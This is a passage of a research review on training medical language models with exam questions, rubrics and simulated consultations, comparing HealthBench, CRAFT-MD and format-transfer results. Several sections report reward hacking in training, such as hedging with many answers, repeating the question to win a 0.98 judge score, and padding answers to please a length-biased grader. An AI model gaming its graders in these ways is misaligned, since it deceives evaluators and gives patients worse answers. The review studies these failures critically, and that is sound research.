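The version trained on short answers was given no options during this training, yet its multiple-choice score rose from 13.4% to 36.8%, only 2.5 points below that of the version trained with options. Practice at comparing options therefore can't account for much of the rise. Both versions were trained on the same medical questions and to end with an answer that a program could extract, and each of these may account for some of it.

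Most of the 25.9 points probably came from learning to give a readable answer, since the step-by-step prompt produced 17.8 of them without any training. The remaining 8.1 points are a better estimate of what training added, but may still be too high because the prompt may not have fixed every unreadable answer.

Without the half of the reward that was for format, the trained model scored 39.6%, practically the same as with it. This is consistent with the previous point, because that half only checked the tags around the reasoning, and an answer without a readable letter still lost the reward for correctness.

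### What carried over to short answers

The gain on short answers is about 3 points with either prompt as the baseline. That is 12% of the multiple-choice gain measured from the plain prompt, or 37% of the gain measured from the step-by-step prompt. The percentages differ only because the multiple-choice baseline changes, so reporting the 12% alone would wrongly suggest that almost nothing transferred.

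A three-point difference is small, and a second training run might give a noticeably different figure. For ranked lists, the plain-prompt comparison shows no transfer. The trained model scores 8.5 points below the step-by-step baseline, but that baseline is hard to trust because the untrained model's lists averaged 186 items with that prompt and were full of repetitions.

The same set of tests includes a comparison missing from Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, between MedGemma 4B and Gemma 3 4B, the general model it was built on. Gemma scored 30.4% with answer options and 36.6% on short answers, while MedGemma scored 37.1% and 43.2%. Medical training added 6.7 points with options and 6.6 on short answers, leaving the gap between formats almost unchanged. These figures count against the idea that medical training made the model dependent on options, although MedGemma's training is not a clean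 example of reinforcement learning on exam items.

### The same exam score and a very different short-answer score

Like the model that Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained, AlphaMed started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and learned from the same questions, with a reward for choosing the correct option. The released AlphaMed model scores about a point higher on multiple choice (40.5% against 39.3%) but much lower on short answers (9.5% against 46.3%) and lists (19.3% against 40.1%). Compared with the untrained model, AlphaMed's short-answer accuracy fell by 34 points, while the other model's rose by 3.

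Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest two reasons. AlphaMed trained for roughly twice as many steps, and its reward lacked the format component that theirs included. They tested each difference separately in smaller experiments, and neither had a substantial effect on performance. Doubling the length of training raised their model's multiple-choice accuracy only to 40.0%. The two differences might still matter in combination, or the cause might be something else in the setup, such as the wording of the training prompt.

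AlphaMed seems to have kept its medical knowledge. When the prompt told it to reason step by step, its short-answer score rose by 15 points to 24.5%, while the base model gained almost nothing from the same instruction. After a further round of reinforcement learning on short answers, AlphaMed reached 38.4%, and a round on lists raised its list score to 57.3% while preserving its multiple-choice ability. It was not trained on the test questions, so it could not have recovered that much by memorising their answers. A simpler explanation is that AlphaMed had the knowledge all along, but training on multiple-choice options led it to respond in a way that could not earn credit on the short-answer test.

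That is somewhat reassuring for a researcher, who can retrain the model or change the prompt, but less so for a hospital choosing between two models by their exam scores. These two models have nearly the same exam score, but with the simplest prompt, one answers about five times as many short-answer questions correctly as the other.

### A second estimate, from questions with a readable baseline

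Qiu and colleagues had a better starting point for measuring transfer because their model already gave readable answer letters before training. They trained it on 18,600 multiple-choice questions, about half in English and half in Chinese, after dropping any that an untrained model answered correctly in all sixteen attempts. For comparison, they trained other copies on 16,000 open questions with short keyed answers, or on both sets together. GPT-4o then graded each model's answers to 1,000 open questions excluded from training.

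| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average on multiple choice (%) | Open questions (%) | Tokens per open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 49.4 | 70 |
| Multiple choice only | 69.8 | 54.0 | 50 |
| Open questions only, word-overlap reward | not given | 50.1 | 7 |
| Both, word-overlap reward | 71.3 | 54.4 | 7 |
| Both, reward from a model | 71.2 | 60.1 | 368 |

Training on multiple-choice questions raised both the multiple-choice and free-response scores by 4.6 points. On this evidence, all of the gain transferred. Taveekitworachai and colleagues found that at most about a third did. The trained model's answers were shorter than before, so a judge's preference for long answers cannot explain the free-response gain.

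The equality is partly a coincidence. The multiple-choice average covers four exams, with gains ranging from 1.2 points on a Chinese exam to 9.5 on MedQA, and a different choice of exams would give a different average. With only 1,000 open questions, a gain of 4.6 points is also barely distinguishable from chance. More seriously, the open questions are rewritten multiple-choice exam items, largely from the same public sources that Qiu and colleagues trained on. Some may therefore have appeared in the training data with their answer options, and a model could answer those from memory rather than by transferring what it learned.

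Qiu and colleagues emphasise that mixed training beat training on open questions alone by 4.3 points. It beat training on multiple choice alone by only 0.4 points, despite using nearly twice as many questions. The 16,000 open training questions therefore added almost nothing to accuracy on open questions. This was because of how the training program marked the answers, as practice in the tested format would normally be expected to help most.

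### Why training on short answers can backfire

Qiu and colleagues scored free-text answers during training with Jaccard similarity, the number of words shared by the answer and the key divided by the number of distinct words across both. The answer "Peutz-Jeghers syndrome" should match the key "Peutz-Jegher syndrome", but it scores only 0.33 because they share one of three distinct words. "Penicillamine" scores 0 because the key contains the misspelling "Pencillamine".

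The measure also penalizes every extra word. If the answer key is "pulmonary embolism" and the model writes "The most likely diagnosis is pulmonary embolism", two of the seven distinct words match, for a similarity of 0.29. The open-question results above counted anything under 0.6 as wrong, so this complete and correct sentence would score zero. The models learned to answer in about seven tokens, which is too few to include any reasoning.

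Taveekitworachai and colleagues used a rule with the opposite weakness. Their program gave the full reward if the key appeared anywhere in the model's answer, so "Pulmonary embolism, pneumothorax, pneumonia or pericarditis" would pass if any one of the four was the key. The model learned to give several answers where one belonged. When a judge instructed to penalise this behaviour marked the test, the model's short-answer accuracy was 25.2%, 18 points lower than before training, even though it had trained on short answers. On ranked lists, where it put several answers into single entries, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 3.6%. Under the same rule, the short-answer accuracy of the smaller Qwen2.5 model, with 3 billion parameters, fell from 35.7% to 27.6%.

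AlphaMed improved from 9.5% to 38.4% under the same rule. The difference may be due to its long earlier training on choosing one option per question, which could have made it less likely to hedge when the new reward favored hedging. Taveekitworachai and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from AlphaMed's later training on lists, where it did not produce the very long lists that several other models did. They recommend training on multiple-choice questions first, then on harder formats.

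Using a language model as the marker avoids the problems with spelling and wording but creates others. In preliminary experiments, Qiu and colleagues used a small model that another team had trained to verify medical answers. The model being trained learned to repeat the question, give no answer, and receive a score of 0.98 out of 1. With a larger reward model, mixed training reached the 60.1% in the last row of the table, the best result on open questions. Qiu and colleagues attribute most of this gain to the model exploiting the judge, because the answers had grown to 368 tokens and GPT-4o is known to favour long answers. They may be right, but some of the improvement could be real, because 368 tokens give a model more space to think than seven. Having people mark a sample of both sets of answers would show how much is real.

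Because of these failures, when training on options beats training on free text, the model may have learned more medicine from the options, or cheating may just have been harder when the answer was a letter. One of Qiu and colleagues' experiments shows how difficult it is to tell. They converted their English training questions to open form and changed nothing else. Training with the original options had raised MedQA accuracy from 59.6% to 69.1%, but training on the converted questions raised it to only 60.5%. Training on the separate set of 16,000 open questions raised it to 68.1%, so practice without options can raise a multiple-choice score almost as much as practice with them. The converted questions may have failed because they were poor questions without their options, or because their answer keys were poorly suited to word matching. The 16,000 open questions did not help in every case.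 They lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro biology from 52.0% to 22.0%, and slightly lowered the multiple-choice average of a newer model, Qwen3-4B.

### Training on ranked lists

A list format permits a model to give several possible answers, which is closer to what a doctor does with an uncertain diagnosis. Taveekitworachai and colleagues tested three rewards for lists. The simplest gave full marks if the keyed answer appeared anywhere in the list. The second divided the reward by the answer's position, so a correct answer in third place earned a third of a point. The third also divided by position but used a language model to check whether an item matched the key.

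All three raised the base model's list accuracy from 40.0% to between 56.6% and 61.6%, but lowered its short-answer accuracy from 43.2% to between 19.0% and 30.4%. This loss depends heavily on the judge that gives the rewards and on the starting model. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, short-answer accuracy after training was 43.2% instead of 30.4%, and list accuracy hardly changed. Practice on lists improved short-answer accuracy for two other starting models, from 35.7% to as much as 40.2% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and from 31.0% to about 40% for OpenThinker3, a general reasoning model.

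An answer key with only one answer per question can also understate the accuracy of lists. The researchers re-marked one of their models' lists for 1,149 MedQA questions, comparing the text with every valid answer written down by medical experts. Under the original key, 233 lists were correct. Another 43 contained an answer that the experts accepted but the key did not. Counting these raises accuracy from 20% to 24%. The original key had marked nearly one in six of the lists with a valid answer as wrong.

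### Imitating a stronger model's answers

Taveekitworachai and colleagues also trained the base model by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce written answers. A larger reasoning model, Qwen3-30B, wrote the solutions in each format, with up to twenty retries per question, and only correct solutions went into the training data. This table compares the results with those of reinforcement learning. Accuracies are in percent, and the untrained model was tested with a plain prompt.

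| Training | Options | Short answers | Ranked lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 43.2 | 40.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on options | 39.3 | 46.3 | 40.1 |
| Imitation, options | 39.6 | 48.0 | 57.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on short answers | 36.8 | 25.2 | 3.6 |
| Imitation, short answers | 37.7 | 46.6 | 51.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on lists, rewards from a judge | 20.5 | 30.4 | 60.9 |
| Imitation, lists | 10.7 | 1.2 | 48.9 |

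The imitation model trained on options did at least as well as its reinforcement-learning counterpart in every format, and far better on lists. The one trained on short answers avoided the collapse, presumably because its training had no reward that encouraged hedging. Only the one trained on lists did badly, because it kept writing lists when the prompt asked for a letter or a single answer, and the program could extract almost nothing from them.

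The September 2025 version of the study concluded that reinforcement learning generalises across formats more robustly than imitation. The January 2026 revision, retitled *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025), concludes instead that imitation gives more stable behaviour and that reinforcement learning is often more brittle, though how brittle depends strongly on the reward design. The first version's figures already fit the later conclusion better, because imitation did better in models trained on options or short answers, and the evidence for reinforcement learning came from the models trained on lists.

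The comparison is not quite fair to reinforcement learning, however. The imitation models were trained on thousands of correct solutions from a teacher model four times their size, and may have picked up medical knowledge and habits of reasoning that the base model lacked. The model trained by reinforcement learning had only its own attempts and a mark for each. The 17.6-point difference on lists between the two models trained on options could therefore come from the method or from the teacher. One way to separate the two would be to train the base model by imitation on its own correct solutions.

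## Scores on HealthBench and other rubric-graded evaluations

HealthBench is a set of rubric-graded conversations that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025. It should show whether training on exam questions makes models better at giving advice, but the necessary scores are missing or unusable for the best-known exam-trained models. There is much better evidence on whether training on rubrics makes models better at exams.

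### How HealthBench scores a reply

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, some with ordinary users and others with health professionals. According to *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, 262 doctors wrote the grading criteria. They wrote about ten per conversation, some worth positive points and some negative. A judge model, GPT-4.1 in the official version, checks the reply against each criterion separately.

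Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, adapted the scoring rule for training:

$$S = \frac{\text{points of all criteria met, positive and negative}}{\text{sum of the positive points}}$$

The table shows how four possible replies to the woman who came back from holiday with a pain in her side and asked whether ibuprofen was OK score on an invented rubric. The long reply does everything a good one should, but it also says that ibuprofen and rest usually settle this kind of pain. The short reply only tells her, in plain words, to go to an emergency department now. The third is just the words "Pulmonary embolism", and the fourth recommends ibuprofen and rest.

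| Criterion | Points | Long reply | Short reply | Bare diagnosis | Ibuprofen and rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to go to an emergency department now | +10 | +10 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains that this pain after a long journey can mean a clot | +7 | +7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks about breathlessness or a swollen leg | +5 | +5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses plain words | +3 | +3 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Suggests that home treatment is enough | −8 | −8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
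| Total | | 17 | 13 | 0 | −5 |
| Score (total divided by 25) | | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0 | −0.20 |

The bare diagnosis scores nothing, although it would earn full marks on the exam item about the same woman. The long reply beats the short one despite its false reassurance, because the points for its broader coverage outweigh the penalty. A better rubric would penalise the reassurance more heavily, but under the scoring rule, points for good coverage can always offset a mistake.

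Ye and colleagues limit each score to the range from 0 to 1, so the last reply would get 0 instead of −0.20. HealthBench itself seems to apply the limit only to the average over all conversations. Several models score exactly 0 on its hardest 1,000 conversations, and if the limit applied to each conversation, they could not have earned a positive score on any of them. A model with a reported score of 0 can therefore have an average well below 0 before the limit is applied.

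Those 1,000 conversations form HealthBench Hard. According to *Baichuan-M2*, no model scored above 32 out of 100 on it when OpenAI released it, and many leading models scored 0. In one conversation, a junior doctor describes a pregnant patient with diabetes whose fasting glucose is near 105 on 16 units of insulin. The guideline threshold for stepping up treatment is 95, and the doctor asks whether to go to 20 units. An exam could present this question as a choice of four doses. The Baichuan team faults the reply from gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, for ignoring the risk of low blood sugar. They prefer their own model's reply, which covers that risk and mentions checks on the fetus and help with diet from a diabetes educator.

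Scores depend heavily on which model grades the answers. Ye and colleagues had three models grade Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, on HealthBench Hard. It scored 14.7 with GPT-4.1 as the grader, 25.0 with Kimi-K2, and 28.8 when it graded itself. GPT-4.1 was the grader for the before-and-after scores below unless stated otherwise.

### Exam-trained models score zero, and so does a base model

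In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested two medical models, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, on HealthBench Hard, and both scored 0.00. HuatuoGPT-o1 was trained on medical questions with checkable answers, and it does reasonably well on exam questions. It scores 63.0% on MedMCQA, against 57.5% for the general model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct scores higher on HealthBench Hard, with 6.3.

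HuatuoGPT-o1-7B's score of 0 doesn't show whether exam training helps with open-ended advice or harms it. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also scores 0. Because both scores are at the minimum, training could have made the replies somewhat better or much worse without changing the score.

MedGemma has no base score because the comparison leaves out the Gemma model it was built on. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 30 medical tests, compares the MedGemma and Gemma families only on tasks with checkable answers, where the medical models do better. The twelve models it tests on open-ended tasks include neither family. The main comparisons in *ConRub-Med*, *InfiMed-ORBIT* and *Baichuan-M2* leave out AlphaMed and m1, another medical reasoning model.

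The Baichuan team first trained their 32-billion-parameter model on tasks with definite answers, including medical questions, mathematics and programming, and only later on tasks graded with rubrics. They report notable gains on harder exams after the first stage but give no HealthBench score for that point. Such a score would have shown how training on checkable answers affects open-ended replies, though it could not have separated the effect of the medical questions from that of the mathematics and programming.

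These comparisons contain no usable before-and-after HealthBench result for a model trained mainly on exam questions, but getting one wouldn't be hard. Warner and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 330 steps on a mixture of multiple-choice questions, medical calculations and diagnostic cases, and tracked its accuracy on those tasks. Running HealthBench before and after a similar run on multiple-choice questions alone would provide that result. It would be best to use all 5,000 conversations, because a small model's starting score on the Hard subset is too close to zero for a decline to show.

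### Training on rubrics

Models trained on rubrics improve enormously on HealthBench Hard.

| Starting model | Training prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (Wang and colleagues) | about 2,000 | 7.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (Wang and colleagues) | about 28,000 | 7.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (Zhu, Xia and colleagues) | 5,166 | 6.3 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B (Zhu, Xia and colleagues) | 5,166 | 9.5 | 33.2 |
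| Qwen3-32B (Ye and colleagues) | 4,000 | 14.7 | 50.0 |

All three teams used group relative policy optimization or a close variant, the same kind of algorithm used to reward correct option letters, but they replaced the answer check with a rubric score. They got their rubrics in different ways. Ye and colleagues trained on the 4,000 HealthBench conversations outside the Hard set, using the doctors' criteria, and in their best run the model graded its own responses. Wang and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for other medical dialogues, giving it similar cases and criteria from those 4,000 conversations as examples.

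Zhu, Xia and colleagues used criteria written by language models instead of HealthBench's own. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each generated 20 to 30 criteria per question, and a fourth model kept only those common to all three. Under simple yes-or-no grading, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 32.7 on HealthBench Hard using the shared criteria, compared with 23.6 to 26.0 using criteria from a single model.

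Their other main change was to the grading. A yes-or-no judge gives a missing fact and a false statement the same score, since neither meets the criterion. Zhu, Xia and colleagues had the judge choose between correct (+1), missing (0) and wrong (−1). Suppose a claim would meet a criterion if true, and has probability *p* of being true. Including it adds *p* to the expected score under yes-or-no grading, so even a wild guess helps. Under three-way grading it adds *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so a guess helps only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

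Three-way grading raised the HealthBench Hard score from 32.7 to 36.4 and shortened the answers. Zhu, Xia and colleagues see signs of reward hacking in the yes-or-no runs, which earned higher rewards in training but did worse on the medical tests overall. The higher rewards are weak evidence of this, because an answer never scores lower under yes-or-no grading than under three-way grading. The longer answers from the yes-or-no models are a better sign that they were guessing more.

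Subtracting points for mistakes doesn't always help. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on rubrics with and without criteria for typical mistakes. The model scored 37.2% either way on a held-out sample of 1,000 HealthBench conversations. They suggest the reason is that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes another model will make. Three-way grading avoids this problem because nobody has to write down the mistakes in advance.

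*Baichuan-M3* (February 2026) compares Baichuan's next medical model with leading general ones. The medical model scored 65.1 on HealthBench overall and 44.4 on the Hard conversations, against 63.3 and 42.0 for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. The report calls this a new state of the art, although a much smaller model from Ye and colleagues had already scored 50.0 on Hard. They trained it on the rest of HealthBench, so its lead doesn't show that it gives better advice in general. The older GPT-5 also has a higher published Hard score (46.2) than GPT-5.2. Differences in how people ran the test could explain this, which is a reason not to read much into gaps of a few points. Companies have released newer general models since February, so Baichuan's lead may be out of date.

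### Exam scores after rubric training

Zhu, Xia and colleagues also tested their two models on five medical exams before and after training. All five have fixed answers, and most are multiple choice. The last row is calculated from their figures.

| Test | 4B before | 4B after | Change | 32B before | 32B after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 6.30 | 38.98 | +32.68 | 9.46 | 33.17 | +23.71 |
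| MedXpertQA | 16.57 | 16.98 | +0.41 | 22.41 | 17.55 | −4.86 |
| DiagnosisArena | 40.70 | 44.20 | +3.50 | 48.60 | 47.20 | −1.40 |
| MedMCQA | 57.52 | 59.12 | +1.60 | 69.04 | 68.59 | −0.45 |
| PubMedQA | 76.40 | 71.80 | −4.60 | 71.60 | 74.40 | +2.80 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 78.36 | 79.49 | +1.13 | 85.22 | 86.08 | +0.86 |
| Mean of the five exams | 53.91 | 54.32 | +0.41 | 59.37 | 58.76 | −0.61 |

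The rubric score rose by 33 points for one model and 24 for the other, while the exam average rose slightly for one and fell slightly for the other, by less than one point in each case. Zhu, Xia and colleagues report that the smaller model's medical average rose from 46.0 to 51.8, but that average includes HealthBench Hard, which accounts for 94% of the rise. Each model had only one training run, so the smaller changes may be noise. The larger model's drop on MedXpertQA is less likely to be noise, since that exam has about 2,400 questions.

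It's surprising that so little carried over, because the training questions were quite exam-like. About 70% came from a collection built by Gunjal and colleagues, in which questions average 45 words and half are about diagnosis. One, for example, asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours.

The reward may explain this. Each training question had about eleven equally weighted criteria, so a criterion that asks for the right diagnosis contributes about an eleventh of the reward, though the diagnosis can matter more if other criteria depend on it. When a model trains on exam items, the right answer earns all or nearly all of the reward. Under the rubric, a model that already gets the diagnosis right half the time can gain more from explaining risks and follow-up on every question than from diagnosing slightly better.

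Scores did rise on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, from 42.0% to 59.4% for the smaller model and from 56.3% to 61.1% for the larger. Training on medical rubrics is unlikely to have added that much knowledge of physics and chemistry. Longer reasoning before the answer or more readable answers seem likelier causes, but then it's odd that the medical exam scores didn't rise too. Perhaps those exams depend more on knowing facts, which extra reasoning can't supply.

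Results from Warner and colleagues fit the same pattern. They rank models by win rate, which summarises how a model compares with others across tests that use different metrics. On open-ended tasks, Baichuan-M3 has a win rate of 0.568, compared with 0.516 for its base model, Qwen3-235B Thinking. On tasks with checkable answers, the two are nearly tied, with 0.598 for Baichuan-M3 and 0.603 for Qwen3-235B Thinking. Warner and colleagues noticed that medical models often ignored formatting instructions, so their program accepts the text of the right option as well as its letter. Formatting errors therefore probably don't explain why Baichuan-M3 shows no improvement on the checkable tasks.

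A model's win rates in the two rankings aren't comparable, because the open-ended ranking covers only twelve models, most of them strong. Comparing Baichuan-M3 with its base model within each ranking is fair. But the 0.052 advantage doesn't isolate the effect of rubrics, because Baichuan-M3 also learned from simulated consultations. It also doesn't prove a wide improvement in open-ended work, because the open-ended tasks include HealthBench itself.

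Its predecessor, Baichuan-M2, looks like a counterexample only when compared with Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the same family as its base. Baichuan-M2 scores higher on checkable tasks (0.552 to 0.500), but as Warner and colleagues point out, it is a reasoning model and Qwen2.5-32B doesn't reason at length. Baichuan-M2 also went through large-scale supervised training and a stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers, either of which could have raised its exam scores. Compared with Qwen3-30B Thinking, a newer general reasoning model of about the same size, Baichuan-M2 scores slightly lower on checkable tasks (0.552 to 0.559) and much higher on open-ended ones (0.476 to 0.413).

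### Clinical knowledge or better coverage

Rubric training barely changes exam scores, which should rise if it taught a lot of new medicine. Most of the improvement on HealthBench therefore probably comes from using existing knowledge differently. Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model that scores 39.0 on HealthBench Hard, well above Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.0) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (10.6), which both helped write its training rubrics. On the MedXpertQA exam, it gets 17.0%, while they get 46.2% and 37.2%, so its higher HealthBench score is unlikely to reflect greater medical knowledge.

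HealthBench also breaks scores down into five aspects of a reply. Wang and colleagues give these figures for their model before training and after training on 28,000 dialogues:

| Aspect | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.8 | 48.9 | +48.1 |
| Context awareness | 0 | 31.3 | +31.3 |
| Accuracy | 24.1 | 38.1 | +14.0 |
| Instruction following | 45.0 | 49.1 | +4.1 |
| Communication quality | 57.5 | 42.1 | −15.4 |

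The model mostly learned to leave less out. Accuracy improved too, but a reply that states more facts has more chances to meet the accuracy criteria, so this isn't clear evidence of new knowledge. Communication got worse. Ye and colleagues found the same trade-off, with more complete replies that were less concise and harder to read. (The gains also include asking for missing facts and sending emergencies to hospital, which need tests of their own.)

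Rubric-trained models can write answers so long that few patients would read them in full. Late in training, the 4-billion-parameter model from *ConRub-Med* averaged about 4,500 tokens per answer, or roughly 3,000 words, and the other versions compared wrote even more. The model that Ye and colleagues trained wrote longer and longer replies until it reached the limit of 6,144 tokens.

Answers don't have to be long to score well, though. The Baichuan team found that its model tended to "cover everything" and added a bonus for short answers, equal to 4 divided by the square root of the length in tokens. An answer of 400 tokens gets 0.2 and one of 1,600 tokens gets 0.1. The bonus applies only when the answers to a question are good enough by the rubric, so the model can't earn it with short, bad answers. Replies became shorter while scores on a sample of HealthBench kept rising, which suggests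 that some of the extra text in other models' answers is padding.

Models may also learn the habits of the people who wrote HealthBench. Wang and colleagues tried training with rubrics written without HealthBench examples. With a different judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the score rose from 7.2 to 10.7, compared with 17.9 when the rubric writer had the examples. About two thirds of that larger gain therefore depended on the examples. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to rubric quality, because the rubrics written without examples were more repetitive and less specific to the case. But the same difference would appear if the examples made the rubrics more like HealthBench's own.

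*ConRub-Med* succeeded without using any HealthBench criteria, which is evidence that models don't need to learn this particular test to score well on it. But its own rubrics reward replies similar to those that HealthBench rewards. The instructions for writing them call for criteria on warning signs, when to seek care, complications and follow-up. They also call for some criteria that the reference answer doesn't meet, so a model can gain points by saying more than the reference does. Two medical experts judged 99.3% of a sample of the criteria clinically relevant, and telling someone when to go to hospital is useful medical advice. A model that learns to give such advice has improved, even if it knows no more medicine than before.

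A judge can miss errors even when the criteria are good. In one training example, about a dose of neutron radiation, the rubric required a final value of 2.14 millirem per hour. One answer gave that value, while another gave 7,690, about 3,600 times too high, because of a unit error. The judge marked both as meeting all seven criteria, and only a direct comparison of the two answers exposed the mistake. A model trained on such scores can raise its score more by adding material than by checking its arithmetic.

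Training a model to imitate good replies doesn't work nearly as well as rewarding it for meeting rubric criteria. HealthBench provides ideal replies for most of its conversations, and Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to reproduce them. Its score on HealthBench Hard, with Kimi-K2 as the judge and no reasoning before the reply, fell from 19.9 to 0.04. They attribute the drop to the lack of written reasoning in the training examples. Gunjal and colleagues also got their lowest score from imitating expert answers, 20.4% on the held-out sample, compared with 34.8% from training on the doctors' criteria. Training on a judge's ratings of each answer from 1 to 10 against a reference, with no rubric, brought the model to 31.7%. Any reasonably informed judgement of a whole answer may therefore provide much of the benefit of a rubric.

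Wang and colleagues argue that their training did more than make good replies more frequent. They had the untrained model answer each case 40 times and kept the answer that scored best on the case's rubric. The most common score for these best answers was about 0.65, while after training the most common score was above 0.85. But repeating the same prompt 40 times is a weak test of what a model can do, because a model that leaves out warning signs once may leave them out every time. A stronger test would be to tell the untrained model to be thorough, mention warning signs and ask about missing facts, and then score it on HealthBench. In the multiple-choice experiments, a better prompt produced most of the apparent gain from training, but the headline HealthBench comparisons don't include an untrained model with a better prompt.

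## Asking for facts, escalating emergencies and talking to patients

A HealthBench reply can earn points for asking about a swollen leg, but nobody answers the question, so the score can't show whether the answer would have changed the model's advice. Tests with simulated patients can show this, as well as how much fact-gathering the writer of an exam vignette (the short case in an exam question) has already done for the model.

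### What a vignette supplies

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained a Google model on simulated consultations. One patient, Wendi, is a 33-year-old office administrator with swollen lips. Two weeks ago she started taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can cause such swelling. An exam question would name the drug, but Wendi opens with "My lips are really swollen." She mentions "a blood pressure pill" if the doctor asks about medicines, and gives its name only if the doctor asks for it.

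The writer of an exam vignette knows the diagnosis when choosing which findings to include, so even mentioning a drug such as lisinopril is a hint. The writer also puts the patient's experience into medical terms. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, turned exam vignettes into conversations with a simulated patient and had dermatologists check a sample. All of the vignettes contained technical medical language, but the simulated patient used it in only 7% of the conversations.

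An exam vignette contains enough facts to find the answer, so the model never has to check whether any are missing. In reinforcement learning on exam questions, a reply that asks "Which blood pressure pill?" gets no reward because it contains no option letter.

### The same cases as an interview

In CRAFT-MD, a test by Johri and colleagues, one language model plays the patient and uses the vignette to answer questions in everyday words. The model under test asks questions until it is ready to diagnose, and then either chooses from four options or gives a diagnosis in free text. A judge model marks the free-text diagnoses.

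Liévin and colleagues ran CRAFT-MD on 1,273 cases with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the general model that they later trained. They call the two ways of presenting a case "Visit" and "Consultation", which is confusing, because in the "Visit" condition the model meets no patient and simply reads the full vignette. In the "Consultation" condition it has to interview the simulated patient. These are the accuracies before training, in percent:

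| | Options shown | No options | Loss without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vignette | 94.2 | 81.3 | 12.9 |
| Own interview | 82.4 | 58.1 | 24.3 |
| Loss from interviewing | 11.8 | 23.2 | |

Removing the options lowers accuracy by 12.9 points, and removing the vignette lowers it by 11.8. Removing both lowers it to 58.1%, which is 11.4 points below the 69.5% expected if the two losses added up.

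Johri and colleagues show the answer options only after the interview, so the options can't guide the model's questions, but they can make up for a poor interview. A model that never learned the name of Wendi's pill might still pick a drug reaction from a list of four. Blind guessing also explains some of the excess loss. Correcting for it lowers 94.2% to 92.3% and 82.4% to 76.5%, which reduces the excess loss from 11.4 points to 7.5.

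Removing the answer options divides the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.7 with the full vignette and by 3.4 after an interview. Measured in odds, then, removing the options does not do much more harm when an interview also replaces the vignette. It seems to in percentage points, because a model with accuracy near 100% can lose a lot in odds while its accuracy falls only a little. This is a good reason to distrust a high exam score as a guide to practice. The model diagnosed 94% of the cases correctly as exam items, but only 58% after an interview without options, the condition closest to a doctor's work.

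GPT-4, one of four older models that Johri and colleagues tested, shows the same pattern with lower scores. Given the vignette, it scored 82.0% with answer options and 48.6% without them; after an interview, it scored 62.7% with options and 26.4% without. Some vignettes fit several diagnoses once the options were removed, which explains part of the drop. This is probably not the largest part, at least for skin diseases, because dermatologists scored 86% on the skin cases with options and 87% without, though they felt unsure about many of them without a photograph.

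A model can lose accuracy in an interview because it never obtains a fact or because it overlooks one among many messages. To tell these apart, Johri and colleagues condensed each interview into a vignette-style paragraph and asked the model for the diagnosis again. With answer options, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 62.7% to 66.9%, recovering about a fifth of what it had lost by interviewing. In the same test, Gemini 3.5 Flash regained 1.1 of the 11.8 points it had lost. If the summaries were faithful, most of the loss came from facts that never entered the conversation.

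GPT-4's questions did help. It named the right disease in 13.3% of cases from the patient's opening complaint alone, 26.4% after an interview and 48.6% from the full vignette, so interviewing achieved a little over a third of the improvement that the full vignette did. In the sample that the dermatologists checked, GPT-4 gathered a complete relevant history in 71% of its interviews, and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model did so in 9%.

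Neither team tested a model before and after training on exam items. The closest comparison is between two versions of the Mistral model. The newer version scored 19.6 points higher on vignettes with answer options, but 1.5 points lower in the hardest condition, interviews without options. Johri and colleagues don't know what Mistral changed in the training, and both versions scored under 10% in those interviews, so the score could not have fallen far.

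### Training in simulated consultations

Liévin and colleagues trained Gemini 3.5 Flash directly on consultations. They used group relative policy optimization, an algorithm that other teams use with exam questions, but each answer was a whole consultation of up to 60 messages, followed by a diagnosis, an urgency level, a management plan and a clinical note. A language model generated about 57,000 cases, a copy of Gemini 3.5 Flash played the patients, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the results.

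An encounter can earn up to 3 points: 1 for the management plan, two thirds of a point for the diagnosis, and a third of a point each for history-taking, communication, documentation and style. Errors such as inventing facts about the patient can lose up to 3 points.

CRAFT-MD played no part in the training. The accuracies on it, in percent, were:

| Condition | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
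| Full vignette, options | 94.2 | 93.7 | −0.5 |
| Full vignette, no options | 81.3 | 84.5 | +3.2 |
| Interview, options | 82.4 | 84.0 | +1.6 |
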